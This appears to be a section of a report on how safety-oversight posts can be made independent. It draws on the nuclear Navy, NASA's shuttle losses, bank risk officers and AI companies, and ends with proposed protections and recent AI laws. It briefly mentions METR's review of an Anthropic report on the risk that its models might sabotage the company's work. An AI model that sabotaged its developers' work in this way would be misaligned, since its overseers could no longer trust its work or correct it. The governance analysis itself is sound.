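The best-known assessment of the programme is in Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle that year. *Report Volume I* credits the nuclear Navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. If accidents happened at random at a constant rate, a run that long would be unlikely at any rate above about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years (5,500 ÷ 3, the usual 95% rule for an event that has never occurred).

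The Navy has lost nuclear submarines despite this record. The Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard and the Scorpion in 1968 with 99. Investigators thought a leak on the Thresher had probably led to a reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The reactor wasn't damaged before the sinking, so nobody counts the loss as a reactor accident, but its protective shutdown may have contributed to the crew's deaths. Rickover's staff later changed the procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

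The eight-year term also can't explain the whole record. By 2003 the Navy had been running reactors at sea for 48 years, and for 27 of them Rickover was in charge without a fixed term. At most, the term helps explain why safety didn't get worse after he left, and his network was still in place then, since the next three heads of the Navy were submariners from his programme.

The Soviet navy, which had nuclear submarines from the late 1950s, had several serious reactor accidents. A coolant leak on the K-19 in 1961 killed at least eight men, and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 killed ten. Safe operation was therefore not automatic, but Soviet designs, budgets and industry also differed from American ones, so this rough comparison can't isolate the effect of an independent director.

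The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed much of the programme's success to its habits. Naval Reactors, the programme's headquarters, wrote down the reason for every technical requirement and expected staff to air minority opinions. If nobody disagreed, managers had to look for objections themselves. Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident since 1996. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session.

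SUBSAFE, a second Navy programme, is a useful comparison because it had no leader like Rickover. The Navy set it up two months after the Thresher sank, to make sure that submarines can keep water out and get back to the surface. A manager who builds or repairs submarines can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from two other groups, one that has the final say on technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress that he held the authority over the requirements as the Navy's deputy commander for ship design (Sullivan, 2003). The only submarine the Navy has lost since 1963 is the Scorpion, which didn't have full SUBSAFE certification, though nobody knows for certain why it sank.

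### Challenger: nobody invited the safety staff

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against it. Their managers reversed the advice after a teleconference with officials from NASA's Marshall centre.

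The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, was surprised that witness after witness never mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and none were on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. Safety offices at the Kennedy launch site mostly reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight.

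NASA also had very few safety engineers at the top. Its chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20, but only two of them worked on the shuttle, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

The safety staff had missed the warning signs too, so the problem wasn't simply that they were silenced. On the first nine shuttle flights, only one O-ring in the joints that later failed had shown damage or a gas leak. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage or a leak. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, said that if his staff had put the figures together, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

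In 1983 Martin Raines, the safety director at the Johnson centre, helped to reduce the flow of information by submitting a change that ended the duty of project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. He later explained that he was trying to streamline the system for a shuttle that NASA now regarded as operational. Sharing his managers' belief that flying the shuttle had become routine was enough to lead him to do this, even if he feared no one.

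The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority over safety across the agency, whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office in July 1986, but its head could mainly set policy and give advice. In 1990 Congress's audit office found that safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw.

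### Columbia: the safety staff were in the room

A piece of foam from the external fuel tank struck Columbia's left wing during its launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

By the Columbia flight in 2003, safety staff attended meetings of the teams that assessed the debris and managed the mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent. Inviting them had, on paper, corrected their absence from the Challenger discussions in 1986, though they lacked the resources and standing to participate effectively.

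Funding was a large part of the trouble. Each programme bought safety services from a centre's safety office, and its budget affected how much it could buy, so the safety experts depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. Their roles also overlapped. One division chief at Johnson advised the shuttle's programme manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which was therefore relying on him to assess his own work.

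Waivers had become normal at NASA. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without images that might have provided the evidence. The board thought this was backwards because the people in charge of a risky operation should have to prove that it is safe.

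Its main remedy was an independent technical authority that would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle
- be the only body able to grant waivers from them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. FlightGlobal journalist Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

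### What NASA set up

In 2005 NASA gave authority over technical requirements to its chief engineer, who delegated it to experts whom the programmes didn't pay. It soon reorganised the scheme around its centres. The current version covers engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, people hold this authority only through a formal chain of delegation from the administrator. Engineers paid by a programme can have influence through their expertise but can't hold the formal authority, which NASA capitalises as "Technical Authority" to mark the distinction.

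The holders must approve any change to or waiver of the requirements they are responsible for, and they sit on the boards that control a programme's decisions (NASA, 2013). So a programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs somebody else's agreement.

This is a real change from 2003, though less than the board asked for. In NASA's *Technical Authroity FAQs* (the misspelling is NASA's), the engineer who holds the engineering authority on a project belongs to the local centre's engineering department, whose managers sign the engineer's appraisal. This keeps the programme manager from punishing a difficult engineer, and the engineer is close enough to the project to know what is going on, which an office at headquarters might not be. But a centre needs work from the big programmes, so its managers may still care whether a programme is pleased.

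### Being consulted and being able to refuse

If a safety officer only has a right to be consulted, the launch goes ahead unless the officer persuades someone to stop it, so an officer who is timid or unsure has no effect. If the launch needs the officer's approval, doubt is enough to hold it up, and the people who want to launch have to supply the evidence.

The power to refuse matters less if a superior can easily overrule it, as happened before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. At the review for Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He judged that the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Scolese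 and O'Connor accepted that reasoning and didn't try to block the flight, and Discovery returned safely.

One can read this as a success because two senior officials disagreed openly and in writing, nobody punished them, and the person responsible for the whole agency accepted the risk in his own name. But it also shows that their refusal had only the force of advice to the administrator. The safe landing doesn't settle whether Griffin was right, since foam had caused no fatal harm on flights before the Columbia accident either. The Navy's director has superiors too, but the director's term of office, a statute and the involvement of two departments make it harder for them to replace a director who won't give way.

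A veto can be misused or used too often. The board wanted the person holding it to have no responsibility for cost or schedule, but such a person loses nothing by delaying a launch and may come to ask for more proof than anyone could provide. Rickover was less tempted to do this because he also had to deliver working ships. The board evidently thought overcaution was a smaller danger at NASA than the pressure to launch, which is hard to dispute after the loss of two crews.

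An adviser with enough expertise can also have a lot of influence without a veto. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre, checks Air Force launches from design to countdown, then sends a formal letter confirming that the rocket is ready. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a 2.9% failure rate for launches under this process, against 14.6% for commercial launches, though the checking doesn't explain the whole gap because the rockets and payloads were different. The shuttle's safety staff, by contrast, lacked the ability to do their own analysis. NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle to fly, but the signature meant little because the office relied on the shuttle programme for its information.

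### What later reviews found

A NASA management council reviewed technical authority in 2018 and left its structure unchanged, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018). The more recent worry is whether NASA still has enough people to make it work. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. When NASA released the panel's report on 2025 in February 2026, it said the panel had named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

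Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's conditions for a sound technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, and that contracts to buy services from companies have blurred who is responsible for safety. An engineer who doesn't have enough colleagues to examine a company's spacecraft can't responsibly approve it or give good reasons for refusing.

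The most recent test of this arrangement involved Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built and operates for NASA. It carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024, and several thrusters failed on the way. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA disagreed and returned it empty that September, and the astronauts came back with SpaceX in March 2025. NASA had put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly, as the Columbia board had said it should.

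NASA's own investigators were much more critical of what came before. They found "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns" alongside the hardware failures, according to NASA. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware", according to Smithsonian Magazine. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, and the safety panel has asked it to declare such events promptly. In 2003 the Columbia board had wanted the technical authority, rather than the programme, to decide what counted as an anomaly.

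## What the cases share and how safety posts can be designed

Hyman Rickover and Paul Moore both annoyed powerful colleagues by taking their jobs seriously, but only Rickover had powerful allies outside his organisation. Moore went to the regulator only after he had lost his job.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Appointed by | Removable by | Tie to the leader | Information | Action | Outcome |
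|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Murati, OpenAI, 2023 | The founders recruited Sutskever; Murati rose under Altman | Altman, but only directors could take Sutskever's board seat | Shared founding; a career under Altman | Altman's conduct, partly second-hand | Warned directors, then backed Altman's return | Both left in 2024 |
| OpenAI safety staff, 2024–26 | Management | Management | Few known | Tests of new models | Tested and advised | Frequent changes, disputed dismissals |
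| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy doesn't specify | Presumably the chief executive | Shared founding, similar stakes | Close knowledge of the models | Approves risk reports with the chief executive | One co-founder succeeded another |
| Paul Moore, HBOS | The bank | The chief executive | None known | Sales culture in the retail arm | Reported it to the audit committee | Dismissed, then replaced from the sales side |
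| Inspectors general, 2025 | President and Senate | President, after 30 days' notice | Closer among the replacements | Audits and subpoenas | Reported to agencies and Congress | Most dismissed without notice |
| Maxwell Taylor, Joint Chiefs, 1962–64 | President Kennedy | President | Former White House adviser, friend of the president's brother | The other chiefs' objections | Played them down, according to McMaster | Became ambassador to South Vietnam |
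| Top military lawyers, 2025 | President | President and defence secretary | None known | Plans that reached their offices | Questioned some of them | Two dismissed, posts lowered in rank |
| Head of Naval Reactors | President | Secretaries of energy and the Navy, jointly | Rickover's main ties were to Congress | Direct reports from ships and shipyards | Sets standards and can refuse | Post survived Rickover's retirement |
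| NASA safety staff, 1986 and 2003 | NASA management | NASA management | None known | Mostly what the shuttle programme supplied | Absent in 1986, largely silent in 2003 | Two shuttles lost, then a stronger formal role |

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often safety posts fail. When an officer quietly talks a leader out of a bad decision, there is rarely an inquiry or a book about it.

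### What ties explain and what they don't

Personal ties explain the most in cases where an officer controlled what information reached other people. Taylor conveyed the other chiefs' views to the president, and Charles Edwards decided what went into his office's reports on Homeland Security, though he also wanted a promotion. There is no sign that anyone had to threaten either man.

Personal ties explain very little about why these officers lost their jobs. Neither Moore nor the Army's top lawyer, Joseph Berger, had a known tie to the man who dismissed him, and Trump removed nearly all the leading inspectors general at once, whatever their relations with him. The officers were mostly doing what their posts required, and a leader with the power to remove them did so. A leader who can dismiss officers freely doesn't need to start with loyal ones. Ties mattered afterwards, in the choice of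 replacements such as Jo Dawson at HBOS and Cheryl Mason at Veterans Affairs.

Money and fear of collapse explain other cases better than personal loyalty does. The shuttle programme's control over money and information is enough to explain why NASA's safety staff had so little influence. At OpenAI, fear that the company would collapse fits Sutskever's reversal better than affection for Altman does, although Sutskever's shares also gave him a financial reason to fear a collapse.

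Some officers fail because they agree with the people they are checking. Martin Raines cut back NASA's safety reporting because he shared his managers' belief that shuttle flights had become routine. Anthropic's officer may share Amodei's reasons for keeping the company near the front of AI development, but no public disagreement has tested this.

Protection from dismissal would have helped Moore. It would have done nothing for Raines, who wasn't afraid of anyone, and little for Sutskever, who feared for the company. Each of them needed a colleague who relied on different people and facts than they did.

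### An insider and an outsider together

In the opening section's invented example, an insider learns of 90% of problems and acts on 40% of those, while an outsider learns of 40% and acts on 90% of those. Each deals with 36% of problems and misses 64%. If a company employs both and their failures are independent, both miss 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of problems, so together they deal with 59%.

Assuming that the two officers' chances of success are independent is optimistic. Suppose instead that something, such as a leader hiding the evidence, stops both officers in half of all cases. For each to succeed 36% of the time overall, each must succeed in 72% of the remaining cases. If their chances are independent in those cases, at least one officer succeeds in 1 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 92% of them, or only 46% of all cases.

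The pair can also beat 59% if the two officers talk. Telling an outsider in confidence takes less courage than stopping a release. Suppose the insider does so in half of the cases that they know about but won't act on. The check then works in three ways:

- the insider acts: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- the insider tells the outsider, who acts: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.24
- the outsider finds the problem alone and acts: 0.37 × 0.36 = 0.13

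The total is about 74%. The figures are invented, but Sutskever used the second route when he sent his memo to OpenAI's independent directors, and so did the staff who told Congress about Edwards.

Insiders and outsiders often fail together because the outsider depends on the insider's information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, and didn't inspect the sensitive evidence itself. That protects secrets, but if Anthropic's staff had misunderstood something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

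A crisis can also silence both officers at once. In November 2023 Sutskever, an insider, changed his position under the threat of mass resignation, and within days the independent directors gave way too. Both officers may also hold back if the same leader chose them, since an outsider who hopes for another contract has a reason to please that leader, as does an employee who hopes for promotion.

So the outsider should be able to see raw evidence, and someone other than the chief executive should choose and pay them. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about auditors. They compare in-house teams, outside firms and a mixture of the two, and favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The in-house head knows the company and can see its most sensitive files, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. This arrangement requires more coordination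 and leaves some doubt about who is responsible for what.

### Measures that protect a safety post

#### Appointment, dismissal and term

If the chief executive alone can appoint and dismiss a safety officer, the officer's job depends on the person whose plans the officer has to question. Giving both decisions to the board removes that dependence. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the current version of the banking supervisors' guidance, recommends that the board also approve other changes to the risk officer's position. That matters because a leader can take away an officer's duties without dismissing them.

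The drawback, as the research on friendly boards suggests, is that a chief executive may confide less in an officer whom the board chose. The measure can also be weak on its own, as at HBOS, where the non-executive directors were themselves critical of Moore. The board should at least hear the officer before it votes.

A fixed term protects the officer only if it is hard to end early. General Brown's four-year term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs didn't stop Trump from dismissing him. The head of Naval Reactors has an eight-year term, and two secretaries must agree to end it early. A term that is hard to end can also leave a company with an officer who isn't good enough. Eight years would be very long in AI, where the job could change completely in two years, so three or four years seems more sensible. A single term is better than a renewable one, because an officer who hopes for renewal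 has a reason to please whoever decides.

Recording the reasons for a dismissal makes it harder for an employer to find an acceptable explanation later. This has few drawbacks apart from the risk of publishing something unfair to the officer or useful to a competitor, which the company can avoid by giving the full reasons only to directors and a regulator. But reasons help only if somebody can reject them or reverse the dismissal. When Trump dismissed inspectors general, he ignored the duty to explain, and the court didn't reinstate any of them.

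#### Information, budget and pay

An officer who sees only what managers choose to show can't object to anything else. NASA's headquarters safety office was in this position. The remedy is a right to see test results, internal messages about risk and the models themselves, without asking the people who made them. Basel's guidance also says a bank's risk officer should be able to meet the board without executive directors present. Moore suggested something similar at HBOS.

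Wider access makes an AI company somewhat less secure, because each extra person who can see its secrets might leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which only a few auditors see the most sensitive material. Tiers could hide what matters, so the officer rather than the research team should decide who needs access to what.

Safety budgets need protection because people rarely push back hard against whoever pays for their work, as NASA's safety offices showed. A board can protect the safety budget by setting it directly, for several years at a time. The board may set aside too much or too little, since nobody knows how much testing next year's models will need.

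Pay is harder to design. An officer who owns shares loses money by delaying a profitable release, and has even more reason to keep quiet if dismissal would mean forfeiting them. But an officer paid only in cash might earn far less than researchers at the same company, and studies have found lower risk at banks with well-paid risk officers. A workable compromise is to pay the officer as much as other senior executives, mostly in cash, and to let the officer keep any shares after a dismissal. Neither step would remove the conflict of interest of a founder with a $14 billion stake.

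#### Disclosure of ties and recusal

Directors can take a friendship into account only if they know about it. Disclosure takes little effort, but it intrudes on private life, and people disagree about when a colleague becomes a friend. Recusal, which means standing aside from a decision, goes further. Edwards should have stood aside from work that involved his wife's part of the department, and a substitute could have done that work.

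Recusal works less well when the tie is to the chief executive, because nearly everything the officer does affects that person. An officer who founded the company with the chief executive would have to stand aside from the whole job. A better arrangement is to limit recusal to particular matters, such as an investigation of the chief executive's honesty, and have an outsider review the rest.

A useful rule in Basel's guidance is that risk managers shouldn't oversee activities they used to run. This would have kept Dawson from overseeing the sales business at HBOS. At an AI company, it would stop researchers from judging the safety of a model they had helped to build, which could exclude many of the people who understand it best.

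#### The power to withhold approval

The shuttle cases showed that the power to refuse a launch is valuable but causes delay. Discovery's launch in 2006 also showed that a refusal is only advice if the chief executive can override it, so the board should hold the power to override, and each use of it should leave a written record.

A less obvious drawback is that approving a decision makes the officer partly responsible for it. Basel's guidance describes the same difficulty with risk officers who sit on the committees that approve loans. They learn a lot there, but may later have to criticise a loan they agreed to. Some banks therefore let them veto loans but not vote for them. Anthropic's officer, who approves risk reports with Amodei, is in the position those banks wanted to avoid.

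A veto alone has a weakness, because the release goes ahead if the officer does nothing. One way to combine a veto with a required sign-off is to have the officer certify that the evidence is complete and that they have no objection, and to let the chief executive decide whether the release is worthwhile.

#### A named successor and a channel outside the company

A leader who can't easily dismiss an officer may wait for a vacancy and leave it open. Silicon Valley Bank and OpenAI's preparedness team both went months without a permanent head of risk. A named deputy who takes over at once keeps the post filled, much as the rule on acting inspectors general does. But a deputy who wants the permanent job has the same incentive to please that Edwards had, so the board should choose the deputy and not promise a promotion.

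A channel outside the company helps when everyone inside has the same loyalty, fear or belief. Congress learned about Edwards through such a channel, and Rickover relied on one for decades. The outside body needs to investigate for itself, which the British regulator didn't do when Moore came forward. Staff also need clear rules about what they may share. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in 2026 was partly about whether they had permission to share material with outsiders, and a short list of approved recipients might have prevented the dispute.

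### Two proposals for AI companies

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed that AI companies copy the protections of independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. His example was OpenAI, where the board could overrule the chief executive. However, the board learned about risks from the Safety Advisory Group, and the chief executive chose that group's members. The membership also changed every year, so members had little time to build up experience.

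Caputo wanted the board to ratify appointments to the advisory group and the preparedness team, and he wanted their members protected from removal. He also wanted a separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth to pay for their work. He accepted that these changes would slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products, and he thought that a company would still need outside regulation.

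One of Caputo's models, the Federal Trade Commission, has since lost its protection in the Supreme Court, but that ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive does not have. Caputo had already argued that the case for independence is stronger inside a company, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's leaders also have to make a profit.

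The larger difficulty is finding someone who could enforce the protections. A board that adopts them can usually repeal them, just as Anthropic's board was able to approve ending the company's unilateral commitment in February 2026. The protections would last longer in an agreement with an outside party, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed a different kind of post, an internal auditor who reports to the board instead of to management. These auditors check whether the company's risk management works, rather than checking its accounts. If a chief risk officer told directors that a model was safe enough, the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment.

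At an AI company, the auditors could ask whether the safety tests covered the right dangers, sit in when researchers discuss worrying results, and check that the company follows its own safety rules. Schuett thought staff might bring concerns to the auditors more readily than to a manager, and that confidentiality would be less of a problem because they work for the company.

Schuett acknowledged that management can capture an audit team informally, that audits slow things down, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He didn't claim that auditors would have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. Auditors might have given the directors better evidence than screenshots that nobody outside a small group had checked. But they would have had to hear the complaints first, and Sutskever was afraid that any wider discussion would reach Altman.

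Auditing also takes time. According to Gomez and colleagues, even a rapid review normally takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. They also warn that auditors who look only at committees and procedures can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security flaws, but it left a known flaw unrepaired and attackers used it. Audits suit slow problems, such as a testing team that has gradually lost its independence, but someone else has to be able to stop a release that is days away.

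### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to prescribing how a safety post is designed. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. Under the code's Commitment 8, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must divide up four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how well the company manages them, and giving the board assurance that risk management works.

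The code then describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. Heads of research or product manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive monitors them and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A board committee oversees both, and a head of internal audit or someone in a similar role reports to it.

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, counts as someone who manages risks, and so does a chief science officer who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither could be the monitoring executive under this arrangement. Their companies could give that role to someone else or try to show that a different structure is suitable.

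Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing power and information. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and must tell the EU's AI Office how they reached the decision. The code doesn't expressly require them to record a safety officer's disagreement, and Commitment 8 has no rule on who may dismiss the officer. It lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities only as one of several examples of a healthy risk culture.

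California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers posts in much less detail and dismissal in much more. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but they don't have to appoint a safety officer. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

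Two rules address problems that defeated earlier officers:

- Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Moore had no such help against the bank's claim that his role was redundant.
- A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff. The judge who refused to reinstate the inspectors general looked only for harm that money couldn't repair.

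Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to show a report to the officer or director it accuses, but any friends that person has on the board will still see it. The list of protected recipients doesn't include outside testing groups or journalists, so SB 53 wouldn't protect a researcher who sent confidential material to METR. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

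SB 53 could also strengthen a safety officer's powers indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and it must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days. If a company wrote its officer's veto into its framework, ignoring the veto would be unlawful. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the publicity might matter. Companies can avoid this by keeping the veto out of the published framework. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties.

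New York's law initially went further. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also protected employees who raised safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 removed all four provisions. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still requires a published framework that covers internal governance. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could restore some of what it removed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

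Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the chief executive for their jobs, though the president could pressure them. A White House task force on advanced AI has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses the auditors and what they can see.

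### One week under two designs

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday its tests show that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. On Wednesday the board dismisses the chief executive for reasons unrelated to the model, after preparing the dismissal in secret.

In design A, the safety officer is an old colleague of the chief executive, who appointed the officer and can dismiss them. The officer gives advice, reports only to the chief executive and has no deputy. In design B, the board appoints the officer for four years. Only the board can end the term early, and it must give written reasons. The officer sees test results directly, and no model can be released without the officer's approval. The board has also named a deputy.

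| Step | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the test result arrives | A researcher tells the officer over lunch | The result reaches the officer automatically |
| Tuesday: the officer responds | The officer warns the chief executive privately, who promises to delay the release | The officer withholds approval and informs the chief executive and the directors in writing |
| Wednesday: the board dismisses the chief executive | Fails here: the promise goes with the chief executive, and the officer doesn't trust the directors enough to tell them | The refusal stands, because it doesn't depend on who is chief executive |
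| Friday: the interim chief executive wants the release to calm investors | The model goes out | The model stays in |
| The following week: staff revolt, the chief executive returns and most directors resign | The officer warns the chief executive again, after the release | Fails here: the new board dismisses the officer for "loss of confidence" and appoints someone who approves the model |

Design A does rather well until Wednesday. The officer hears early and the chief executive listens, as the case for friendly monitors would predict. It fails even though both mean well, because the warning exists only in a private conversation. Sending the board a written copy on Tuesday would have prevented the failure. But an officer who knew or suspected what the directors were planning might see such a copy as a weapon against a friend.

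Design B protects the officer from the chief executive but not from a change of board. A refusal one day before the dismissal could also make staff think the officer was part of the plot. The deputy would take over after the officer's dismissal, but the new board could replace the deputy too.

An officer's refusal has to remain in force after the officer is dismissed. The company could adopt a rule that a new officer can lift the refusal only after an outside reviewer has seen the same test results. The rule could also require the company to tell a regulator about the dismissal before it takes effect. An agreement with the regulator would stop the new board from simply deleting the rule. If the officer was wrong, the rule would delay a harmless model until the review was done, while competitors released theirs.
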